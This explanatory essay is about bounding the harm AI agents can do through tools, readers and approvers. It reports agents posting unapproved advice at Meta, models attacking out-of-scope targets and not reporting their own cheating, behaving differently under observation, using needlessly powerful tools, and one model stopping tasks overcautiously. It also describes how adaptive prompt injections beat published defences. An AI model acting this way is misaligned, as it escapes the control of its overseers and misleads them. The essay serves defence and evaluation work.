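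The online shop gives its agent one customer's record at a time. If the harness selects the record from the customer's login and starts each conversation with an empty context and no shared memory, the agent can't reveal one customer's information to another. It could still disclose the record of the customer it is serving. Reddy and Gujral argue more generally that an AI system can leak only what it can see, so restricting what it sees limits the damage.

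An agent that sees only one record at a time can't notice that 30 customers have complained about the same courier, or that two accounts share a stolen card. The shop could have ordinary software count the complaints and give the agent only the totals. It would also have to withhold totals for very small groups, because they can identify a person. But that rule would not have protected the new employee's salary, because the two totals that revealed it covered 11 and 12 people.

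## Harm that passes through a person

Suppose the online shop removes all of its support agent's tools and keeps the agent only as a chat window where employees can ask for advice. The agent can no longer read records or issue refunds, but the employees who read its answers can. If it wrongly tells the database manager that 4,000 customer accounts are duplicates and she deletes them, the shop loses the records through her access instead of the agent's.

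An operator can add readers to the four-step search like any other item. If the agent holds permissions P and its m readers hold permissions H₁ to Hₘ, the effects it could bring about lie within

R(P ∪ H₁ ∪ … ∪ Hₘ)

For an agent with no tools, P is empty, and every effect in the result comes from the readers' access. The formula assumes readers will do anything the agent suggests, so it greatly overestimates what will happen. But it helps the operator see which readers matter. The same false advice does far less damage if it goes to a packer who can only print address labels.

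An agent can lead a reader to do harm in three ways. It may persuade an administrator that it deserves more access, which changes what she wants to do. It may misinform her, as with the duplicate accounts, so that she does harm while trying to do her job. Or it may help someone who already intends harm and lacks only the knowledge. A colleague who checks the facts would catch the false claim about duplicates, but someone planning a crime alone has no colleague checking the work.

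### Bad advice at Meta

In March 2026, an agent contributed to a security incident at Meta only by writing a forum post. The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* first reported the incident. An employee had asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent then posted its advice there without the engineer's approval.

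The employee who had asked the question followed the advice. According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, this gave employees unauthorised access to sensitive company and user data for nearly two hours. (ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* gives the time as over two hours.) Meta rated the incident Sev 1, its second-highest severity level, and said that nobody had mishandled user data.

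A Meta spokesperson told The Verge, in a statement that Futurism quotes, that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". The spokesperson added that a disclaimer identified the author as a bot and that the employee knew this. The statement fairly describes what the agent did, but it also shows how little an agent needs to do to cause harm. A list of the agent's tools would have included one for posting text to colleagues, and few people would have connected that with exposing user data.

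Requiring approval for each post would have given the engineer a chance to stop the advice, but only if the engineer recognised the mistake. Without a posting tool, the agent would still have shown the advice to the engineer, who could have pasted it into the forum. Limiting the employees' own access is more dependable. A rule that a second person must confirm any change that opens user data to more people protects against bad advice from both agents and colleagues. Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) reports that an employee told The Information other security issues had made the incident worse, so the advice doesn't fully explain it.

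### Persuasion against trained humans

The Meta employee wanted a correct answer and got a wrong one. An agent could also try to change what a reader wants. The best evidence on how well models do this is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared several leading models with human persuaders, including professionals, in four experiments with 6,923 people.

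In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. Software randomly assigned participants to talk with a model, a human or, as a control, ChatGPT about something non-political. Nobody told them whether their partner was human.

Hackenburg and colleagues gave the humans strong reasons to do well. For all groups except the random laypeople, the best persuader won £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the issues. The table gives each group's effect on opinion compared with the control conversation, in points on the 100-point scale.

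| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect on opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a tournament of 1,154 laypeople | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 8 more hours, practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

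Of the people who had opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the groups of humans.

Much of the lead seems to come from speed. The models wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held a model to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted the change in opinion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had made things up.

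An operator could use this result by having the harness cap the length of an agent's answers and slow them down. That would make the agent less persuasive, but the slowed model still matched world-level debaters.

Withholding personal data from the agent is a less certain remedy. An agent that knows a reader's history could tailor its arguments, but researchers disagree about how much more persuasive this makes them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts a 2024 study, which found that messages fitted to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, with a 2025 study by Hackenburg's group, which found only small effects.

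In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence. So the models' advantage extends to at least one kind of action.

Most of the effect on opinion fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the humans' effect. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months. This fading matters a great deal for elections but less for an agent's operator, because an employee persuaded to delete a database needs to stay convinced only until they delete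 it.

### What volunteers can't show

Hackenburg and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies, and paid them about £12 an hour. These people had agreed to a long conversation with a stranger, and many came back for several sessions. The sample doesn't include people who would have ignored the first message or closed the window after the second. The models' lead was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined, but all 49 consisted of people who had signed up.

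The participants also had little at stake. One who changed her mind about a policy lost nothing, and one who gave to a well-known charity gave away money she had just received. An administrator has probably been trained to refuse requests for a password, and if she hands one over, she breaks a rule and may lose her job. No ethics committee would let researchers persuade unsuspecting administrators to do real damage, so consenting volunteers will always be the main source of evidence.

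The experiments therefore support the claim that models can change people's minds better than skilled humans can, at least in text. They don't show how often an agent could talk an employee into misusing her access. The average effect may also be the wrong measure of this risk. If an agent advises 1,000 employees and needs only one to agree, the harm depends on the most persuadable employee, so a small average effect is little reassurance.

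### Help for someone who already intends harm

When an agent assists someone who already intends harm, it doesn't have to change their mind. That person supplies the equipment and carries out the act, so the amount of harm depends on how much the agent's answers add to what the person could have done anyway.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI models help novices with one dangerous skill. For eight weeks, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had objectives but no instructions. Half could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen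 for dangerous requests.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, as did 5 of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models making success much less likely or more than twice as likely. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group to succeed and chose the size of the trial accordingly. They estimate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

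Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the easiest of the three core tasks, growing cells, 68.8 per cent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others. The difference just missed statistical significance. The model group also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

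Models seem to help novices much more with computer-based work than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. Laboratory work takes skills that are hard to learn from text. Participants in both of Hong's groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, and the models often gave wrong answers when participants asked for genetic sequences.

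The trial ran from June to August 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, partly for this reason and partly because better software around a model could make it easier for novices to use. But they supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

Taking tools away from the models would have made little difference to this trial, because the participants did the laboratory work themselves. The controls relevant to this kind of assistance limit what a model will answer and who can buy the materials. Limits on buying also restrict access, but they restrict the person's access rather than the agent's, and the firm that runs the agent usually doesn't control them.

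### When a person approves each action

Companies often rely on a person's approval to limit agents that have powerful tools. But what the agent writes can influence the approver. If she knows about the action only from the agent's description, her decision isn't the independent one that OpenAI's maximum completed effect assumes.

A coding agent might ask for permission to "remove temporary files from the old storage area" when the folder it names contains the only backups. Even if the harness requires the approver to agree to the exact call, she still has to know what the folder contains, and the quickest way to find out is to ask the agent. Its answer may be wrong even if it isn't trying to deceive her. If PocketOS's agent had asked before deleting the volume, its request might well have included its wrong guess about what the deletion would affect.

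Approvers also stop paying attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue". Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an Anthropic figure that users approved 93 per cent of Claude Code's requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97 per cent. Neither figure proves carelessness, since most commands are harmless and deserve approval.

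A controlled test is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected the command 13.6 per cent of the time. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers saw the command itself, so a misleading description from the agent can't explain the result.

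They were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, and people may take more care with their own projects. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the comparison, because it was introducing auto mode as a replacement for manual approval. In auto mode, a classifier reviews each tool call and blocks those it judges destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The classifier blocked 89 per cent of the commands in the test.

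Anthropic's data from real sessions are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety system flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm.

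Many users turn off some or all permission requests. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered Python or a similar language, which let the agent do almost anything without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

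Even an attentive approver can end up approving a dangerous request if an agent keeps asking. If she rejects 90 per cent of dangerous requests and her decisions are independent, the chance that she approves at least one rises from 10 per cent with one request to about 41 per cent with five. An agent that rewords a rejected request and tries again gets more chances, so the harness should treat the reworded request as the same one, or end the task after a few refusals.

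Operators can make approval stronger by asking for it less often and by giving the approver information that didn't come from the agent. For a refund, the harness could show the order, the amount and the delivery company's record of the parcel, with the agent's reasons underneath. Fewer and larger decisions may also get more attention. Anthropic found that users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposed, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. The higher rate suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't measure how well they spot danger, because some of them probably wanted a different design.

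### Restricting the answer itself

If readers can't reliably judge what an agent writes, an operator can restrict what it may write. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) considered this in *Thinking inside the box* for an imagined Oracle AI, which is far more intelligent than people and can only answer questions. As LessWrong's *Oracle AI* notes, they discuss both the physical barriers around it and the danger that it might manipulate the people who question it. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted system but still potentially dangerous.

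An operator can reduce an oracle's influence by fixing the format of its answers, restricting them to a few bits, and limiting who reads them. The strictest format is a single yes or no, which leaves no room for argument or for the many claims that made the models in Hackenburg's experiments so persuasive. It also can't suggest an action the reader hadn't thought of.

To see what remains, let Y be the set of permitted answers, and let act(y) be what the reader has decided in advance to do on receiving answer y. The effects that the agent can bring about through this reader are then

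{act(y) : y ∈ Y}

If the agent can answer only yes or no, its answer can lead to at most two planned actions. The shop might ask whether a refund request looks genuine, then pay up to $50 if yes and pass the request to an employee if no. The worst result is a wrong payment of $50. But if the shop asks whether it can safely delete an old database and the agent wrongly answers yes, the shop could lose everything PocketOS lost. The harm therefore depends on the action tied to each answer, even when the agent sends only one bit. It also depends on whether the reader follows her plan, since an unexpected "no" may lead her to improvise.

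Limiting the agent to a few answers is therefore safest when the reader could accept any of them. For example, the shop could let the agent choose among five couriers the shop has already vetted. A bad choice might waste a few dollars or delay the parcels by a day, but it couldn't send them to a thief.

A series of short answers can also convey a lot of information. There are 2ⁿ possible series of n yes-or-no answers, so 20 answers can distinguish more than a million possibilities. Someone who wants help with a crime could use them to work through a procedure one choice at a time, or could ask whether a plan they already have would work. A manager who asks ten such questions about reorganising a department lets the agent choose among up to 1,024 outcomes, and she may have considered only a few of them. The operator can limit the number of questions and clear the agent's memory after each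 one. Clearing the memory makes it harder for the agent to pursue an aim across several answers, but it doesn't help if each new question describes the results of the last.

Limiting who reads an agent's answers works best when those readers can't act on them alone. A hospital could send an agent's dose suggestions to a pharmacist who advises on prescriptions but can't write them. A doctor would then have to agree before any patient received the drug. If the pharmacist simply forwards the suggestion, the doctor becomes a reader too, and the hospital has gained little.

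Little of what people want from agents fits such formats. A programmer wants a program, and a customer whose parcel is late wants an explanation. Nobody can decide in advance what to do about every program or explanation an agent might write. Readers can check some long answers without trusting the agent. For example, a school can use ordinary software to confirm that a proposed timetable never puts a teacher in two rooms at once. But the software can't tell whether the timetable is good, and most advice can't be checked this way.

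Restricted answers are more practical between two pieces of software. FIDES already uses them when it has a separate model read an email and return only yes or no to the main model. Claude Code's classifier also only allows or blocks a command, but wrongly allowing one can do as much harm as the command itself.

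## What still has to be measured

The online shop can check by inspection that its support agent never refunds more than $1,000 in a day. An engineer reads the payment service's rule, which allows 20 refunds a day of up to $50 each, and confirms that every refund goes through that service. The engineer then uses the agent's own credential to request a 21st refund and one of $51. Ordinary software mostly treats identical requests alike, so a few well-chosen tests give good evidence that the limit holds, though the engineer should also try two requests at the same moment.

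The shop has to run trials to estimate how often the agent will put a private detail into a draft where it doesn't belong. Inspection can't establish that rate, because a language model may answer the same message differently tomorrow, or if the customer rewords it. Even trials give only a range of likely rates.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose the agent leaks something in a fraction p of drafts, and each draft is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no leak in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that n clean trials leave open, at 95 per cent confidence, is the p for which this chance is 5 per cent:

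p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 300 clean trials, p is about 1 per cent. If the shop then has the agent write 500 drafts, and the rate really is 1 per cent, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3 per cent

and the shop should expect about five. An agent can therefore pass a test of 300 trials without a single failure and still be almost certain to fail in use.

Supporting a claim of less than one leak in 10,000 drafts would take about 30,000 trials without a leak. This can be cheap if the tasks are short. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran 13,600 short simulated tasks on hosted models for about $118, so 30,000 would cost around $260. Long tasks can cost much more. In a test reported in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), models tried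 to break into a simulated company network, and the median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. At that price, 30,000 runs would cost about $5 million.

The trials also have to be independent. Running the same 30 customer messages ten times gives 300 results but covers only 30 situations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has released a tool called optstop that keeps running trials where the results are uncertain and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough. This saves computing time, but it can't make up for types of customer missing from the messages.

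The refund limit works without any of these measurements. If 500 customers a day ask for refunds and the agent wrongly pays 1 per cent of them, the shop loses up to $250. If somebody finds a story that fools the agent every time and all 500 use it, the agent would pay out $25,000 without the limit, but the payment service stops at 20 refunds, or $1,000. The shop therefore needs the error rate to estimate its usual losses, but not the worst case. No similar limit applies to private details in drafts, so if the error rate rose from 1 to 100 per cent, staff would have 500 bad drafts a day to catch.

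### Attackers who adapt

The calculation holds only if the trials resemble what the agent will meet in use, and an attacker can make sure that they don't. Suppose one wording in 10,000 gets past a defence. A random sample of 300 wordings would include no such wording 97 per cent of the time, but an attacker who finds one can use it in every message.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, measured how much difference this makes. Their attacks, described earlier, beat most of 12 published defences more than 90 per cent of the time. The original tests of those defences mainly used fixed lists of known attacks, or general attack programs not adapted to the defence.

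In the adaptive attacks, a program writes a text, tries it on the defended model, scores the result and uses the score to write the next attempt. One version trains a language model to write better attacks. Another keeps the most successful texts and has a language model vary them. Human attackers in a contest followed the same process.

The Prompt Sandwiching defence repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model doesn't lose track of it. Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1 per cent against these defences, but the search attack's success rate was above 95 per cent against both. One successful attack on Prompt Sandwiching presented the attacker's task as a security check that the agent had to complete before doing what the user wanted, so repeating the user's request didn't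 help. Human contestants found 178 successful attacks on Prompt Sandwiching and 265 on Spotlighting.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break, so they gave their attacks plenty of computing power. The shop therefore shouldn't expect 95 per cent of ordinary spam to succeed. But it also can't use the 1 per cent figure as its risk, because that figure comes from a fixed set of attacks and a real attacker can write new ones.

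Skilled testers may also give up too early and miss a usable attack. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of ChatGPT Agent by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center's experts found two flaws and at first judged them useless to an attacker because of other protections. They later combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the combination worked about half the time.

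### More powerful tools than the task needs

Agents also use more access than they need when nobody is attacking them. Yang, Bu and colleagues measured this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) with a benchmark called ToolPrivBench. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to record that an employee has a new manager. Three of the agent's tools make the change through the personnel system, with its usual checks and notifications. The other three have much broader powers than the job requires, and one edits the staff database directly, skipping those checks.

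The benchmark has 544 such scenarios, in fields from healthcare to cloud infrastructure. Each gives the agent three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six can do the job alone. Two language models and then human reviewers checked this, since choosing a powerful tool would be reasonable if the ordinary ones couldn't finish the task. The agent has five turns. An ordinary tool may return a temporary error unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. Yang and colleagues counted how often an agent used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones.

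Six of the eleven models chose a powerful tool in more than 30 per cent of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate at 64.9 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 per cent. Errors made this much more common. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool straight away in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

General safety training didn't reliably help. When Yang and colleagues trained an older Qwen model to refuse harmful requests, its harmful behaviour score on another benchmark fell from 41.9 to 6.7 per cent, but its use of unnecessarily powerful tools rose from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent. Training aimed at reducing that use worked better, with little loss of general ability, but Qwen3-8B still used such tools in 27.0 per cent of scenarios.

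### Telling the model how powerful each tool is

Parkinson and colleagues ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models in October 2026 to test whether labels would help. They labelled each tool's description with its type of access (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. In a further condition, they also told the model to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry before moving to a stronger one. The first call to each ordinary tool failed, and the second succeeded.

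The table gives results for six of the models, as percentages of scenarios. "Too early" means the model used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones.

| Model | Too early, no labels | Too early, labels | Too early, labels and instruction | Finished without a powerful tool, no labels | Same, labels | Same, labels and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 40.6 | 16.2 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 12.7 |
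| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 | 19.1 | 2.9 | 18.8 | 21.5 | 51.1 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 | 5.7 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 | 5.5 | 1.7 | 5.5 | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 50.9 | 52.4 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 20.0 |

Labels alone cut early use of the powerful tool most for Qwen3.5-397B, by 19.3 percentage points. But most of that model's calls to the powerful tool only came later. It would try all three ordinary tools, get an error from each and then use the powerful one. The benchmark's main measure doesn't count this later use. Retrying any of the ordinary tools would have worked, and the model did so more often when it was also given the instruction.

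An unrelated note in the same format, giving each tool's typical response time, didn't reduce early use for any model and raised the rate by 12.1 points for DeepSeek. Adding a harmless field to a tool's description may therefore change how the agent uses the tool.

GPT-5.2 made no early use of a powerful tool in 544 scenarios, but the 95 per cent interval for that rate still runs from 0 to about 1 per cent. It also used a powerful tool in 2.4 per cent of scenarios after trying all the ordinary ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a low rate for a different reason. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, so without labels it finished only 19.9 per cent of the tasks by any route. That is cautious, but a company would have to finish the other 80 per cent of the tasks some other way.

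These rates depend heavily on the test conditions. Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1 per cent of scenarios when no tool failed, and used one early in 56.6 per cent when there were failures. An operator who tests only while every service is running will therefore get a much lower rate than one who tests during an outage. On the same scenarios, Llama-3.1-8B had a rate of 55.9 per cent in Yang's tests and 12.9 per cent in Parkinson's. Parkinson and colleagues note that the two studies differed in the order of the tools and the way the model was run. In their runs, Llama often responded to an error by calling a tool that didn't exist, which lowered its rate without making it safer.

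Ordinary tools were enough in all of these scenarios. If the operator had withheld the powerful tools, none of the models could have used them, though they would have had to wait for a temporary error to clear. Some real tasks do need an administrator's tool, and measurement matters for those tasks. Parkinson and colleagues recommend using labels in addition to enforced limits, not instead of them.

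### Actions outside the permitted scope

In September 2026, AISI reported how often OpenAI's models attacked software that a security test had placed out of bounds. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). The runs were simulated, and AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block this activity, so the rates don't measure how often this happens in customers' use. Astra still occasionally completed an attack when AISI stated the permitted scope more clearly in the instructions.

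OpenAI's own tests ranked the two newer models in the opposite order. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI found that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra 0 per cent. OpenAI also ran a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and describes Astra as better at staying within its authorised scope. Both sets of results may be right, because the tests presented different temptations. A company that deploys Astra can't assume that either figure applies to its own use, and the evidence is too mixed to support the general claim that Astra is better behaved than Sol.

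AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of its test. A model that notices signs of a simulation might behave better because it expects someone to be watching, or worse because it believes nothing real is at stake. AISI has built software that imitates real working environments more closely, which should reduce the problem.

Whoever runs the trials has to count failures from the record of tool calls, because an operator can't rely on the agent to say what it did. In tests for what AISI calls cheating, which means using out-of-scope or prohibited actions to reach a goal, every model tried to cheat, and the models didn't reliably report it when asked. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives a rate of 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

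### Offering the model fewer tools

A harness can also decide before each step which tools the model may call. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, tested how far this reduces successful injections and whether it stops the agent from finishing its work. Their method shows the model a tool only if the tool helps with the next step and, for anything riskier than reading, only if a trusted step has already authorised it. If F is the set of tools useful for the next step, s is what the agent's work has established so far, and α(t) is the set of confirmations that tool t requires, the visible tools are

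V = {t ∈ F : t is low-risk, or α(t) ⊆ s}

An agent that summarises an email never has access to the send tool, because the task doesn't need it. If an agent has to make a payment, it gets the transfer tool only after the payment has been confirmed.

The harness computes F by finding the route to the goal with the lowest score. A route's score is its number of calls plus λ times its total risk, where a read counts 0, a reversible change 1 and an irreversible action 4. With λ at 2, the risk of one irreversible action adds as much to the score as eight extra calls.

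Iyer and Babu gave a simple program access to a simulated office with 100 tools. The program carried out every injected instruction whose required tool was visible to it, so no model would do worse. The table compares ways of choosing which tools are visible.

| Tools visible at each step | Injections that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 100% | 100% |
| The ten that best match the request's keywords | 100% | 100% |
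| Those that could run at that point | 75% | 100% |
| Those on the shortest route to the goal | 25% | 100% |
| The full method, λ = 0.5 | 0% | 89% |
| The full method, λ = 2 | 0% | 100% |

With λ at 0.5, the harness sometimes chose a short route through a risky tool, then stopped because the tool had not been authorised. Half the tasks that needed authorisation failed this way. With λ at 2, the harness chose the longer route through the confirmation, and no tasks failed this way.

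Seven real models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-OSS 120B, showed the same pattern. Injections succeeded in 25 per cent of trials when the models saw every tool on the shortest route, and in none with the full method. The extra confirmation steps increased the number of tokens (the units of text the models process) by about 17 per cent.

The harness refuses calls to hidden tools, so the absence of successful attacks in 240 trials follows from the design, and the trials mainly check that the software implements it. Treated as a statistical sample, the result would still allow a success rate of up to about 1.2 per cent. Iyer and Babu also tested what happens when the design's main assumption fails and injected text can forge a confirmation. The success rate then went back up to 25 per cent.

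The evidence that tasks don't suffer is weaker. Iyer and Babu wrote the tasks, the attacks and the tool descriptions themselves. The 25 per cent figure is just the share of their attack tasks that had a risky shortcut (20 of 80). A real harness would have to work out the route from a user's request and from tool descriptions that may be wrong. The method also opens a gap that Dongol's fence would close. In one task the agent replies to a colleague's email, and reading the email counts as confirming the recipient, so the send tool becomes available just after the agent has read text that a stranger might have written. Iyer and Babu state that the method doesn't prevent misuse of a tool once it has been authorised.

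### What a safety statement should list

Their paper sets out what the attacker can do, what the attacker is assumed unable to do, which harms the method prevents and which it doesn't. An operator could describe a deployed agent in much the same way. The statement should list the harms that the design excludes, the assumptions behind each exclusion, the harms that trials have measured, with their rates and conditions, and the changes that would make any of these claims void. Here is one for the shop's support agent, with invented test results:

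| Harm | Claim | Basis | Void after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion of records | Excluded | No tool or credential within reach can delete; no program acts on the drafts | A new tool, a wider token, or a program that reads the drafts |
| Wrong refunds | At most $1,000 a day in total | The payment service refused a 21st refund and one of $51 | A higher limit, or a second copy of the agent with its own count |
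| Private details in drafts | 2 of 300 drafts; likely rate 0.1 to 2.4 per cent | Trials with ordinary customer messages | A new model, new instructions, or a new kind of record |
| The same, under attack | Not known | Only fixed attacks tried | |
| Staff misled by a draft | Not measured | | |

The last two rows are as important as the others. A reader who sees only "2 of 300" may assume that it covers attacks.

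The refund row gives a total because a limit on each call doesn't limit the total across many calls. Surapani and colleagues found that the lack of limits on combined effects was among the main gaps in existing ways of authorising agents. An operator whose systems only check calls one at a time should say so, and should work out the largest loss that could occur before the next human review.

Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, go further and argue that the harness, not the model, should be responsible for safety. They point out that a violated rule leaves a visible trace, which people can act on within hours, whereas a flaw in a model's training can stay hidden. This argument is persuasive for deletion and payments, but much less so for misleading drafts, where no rule can recognise the harm. Their other proposal, which is useful in both cases,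 is that the harness should accept a task as finished only with evidence such as test results or a record of changed files. They found such a check documented in only two of the 12 agent systems and harnesses they examined.

### Changes that void a claim

Adding a tool or widening a token's permissions can undo an exclusion, so the operator has to repeat the four-step search. Removing a tool can't undo an exclusion, but it may change a measured rate. In ToolPrivBench, models turned to more powerful tools when a tool kept failing, and a model that has lost its usual tool is in a similar position.

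Every rate has to be measured again for a newer model, even one that is better in general. GPT-5.5 completed no out-of-scope attacks in AISI's simulation, but the same was not true of its successors. Harms that were ruled out because the agent lacks the necessary access stay ruled out when the model changes. But if only a barrier prevents a harm, a stronger model may get through it.

A finding that a network withstood a leading model can be dangerously out of date within a few months. A recent example is Zero Energy, AISI's simulated company network. It had separate zones, encrypted or signed internal traffic and protection on each machine, and AISI had not planted a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. In December 2026, Help Net Security reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had gained administrative control in every run they completed.

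AISI reported that, in its test, the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, one of Windows' main protections didn't run on the machines, and the network was smaller and simpler than most companies' networks. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the network's design, warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but still told British organisations to revisit their risk assessments.
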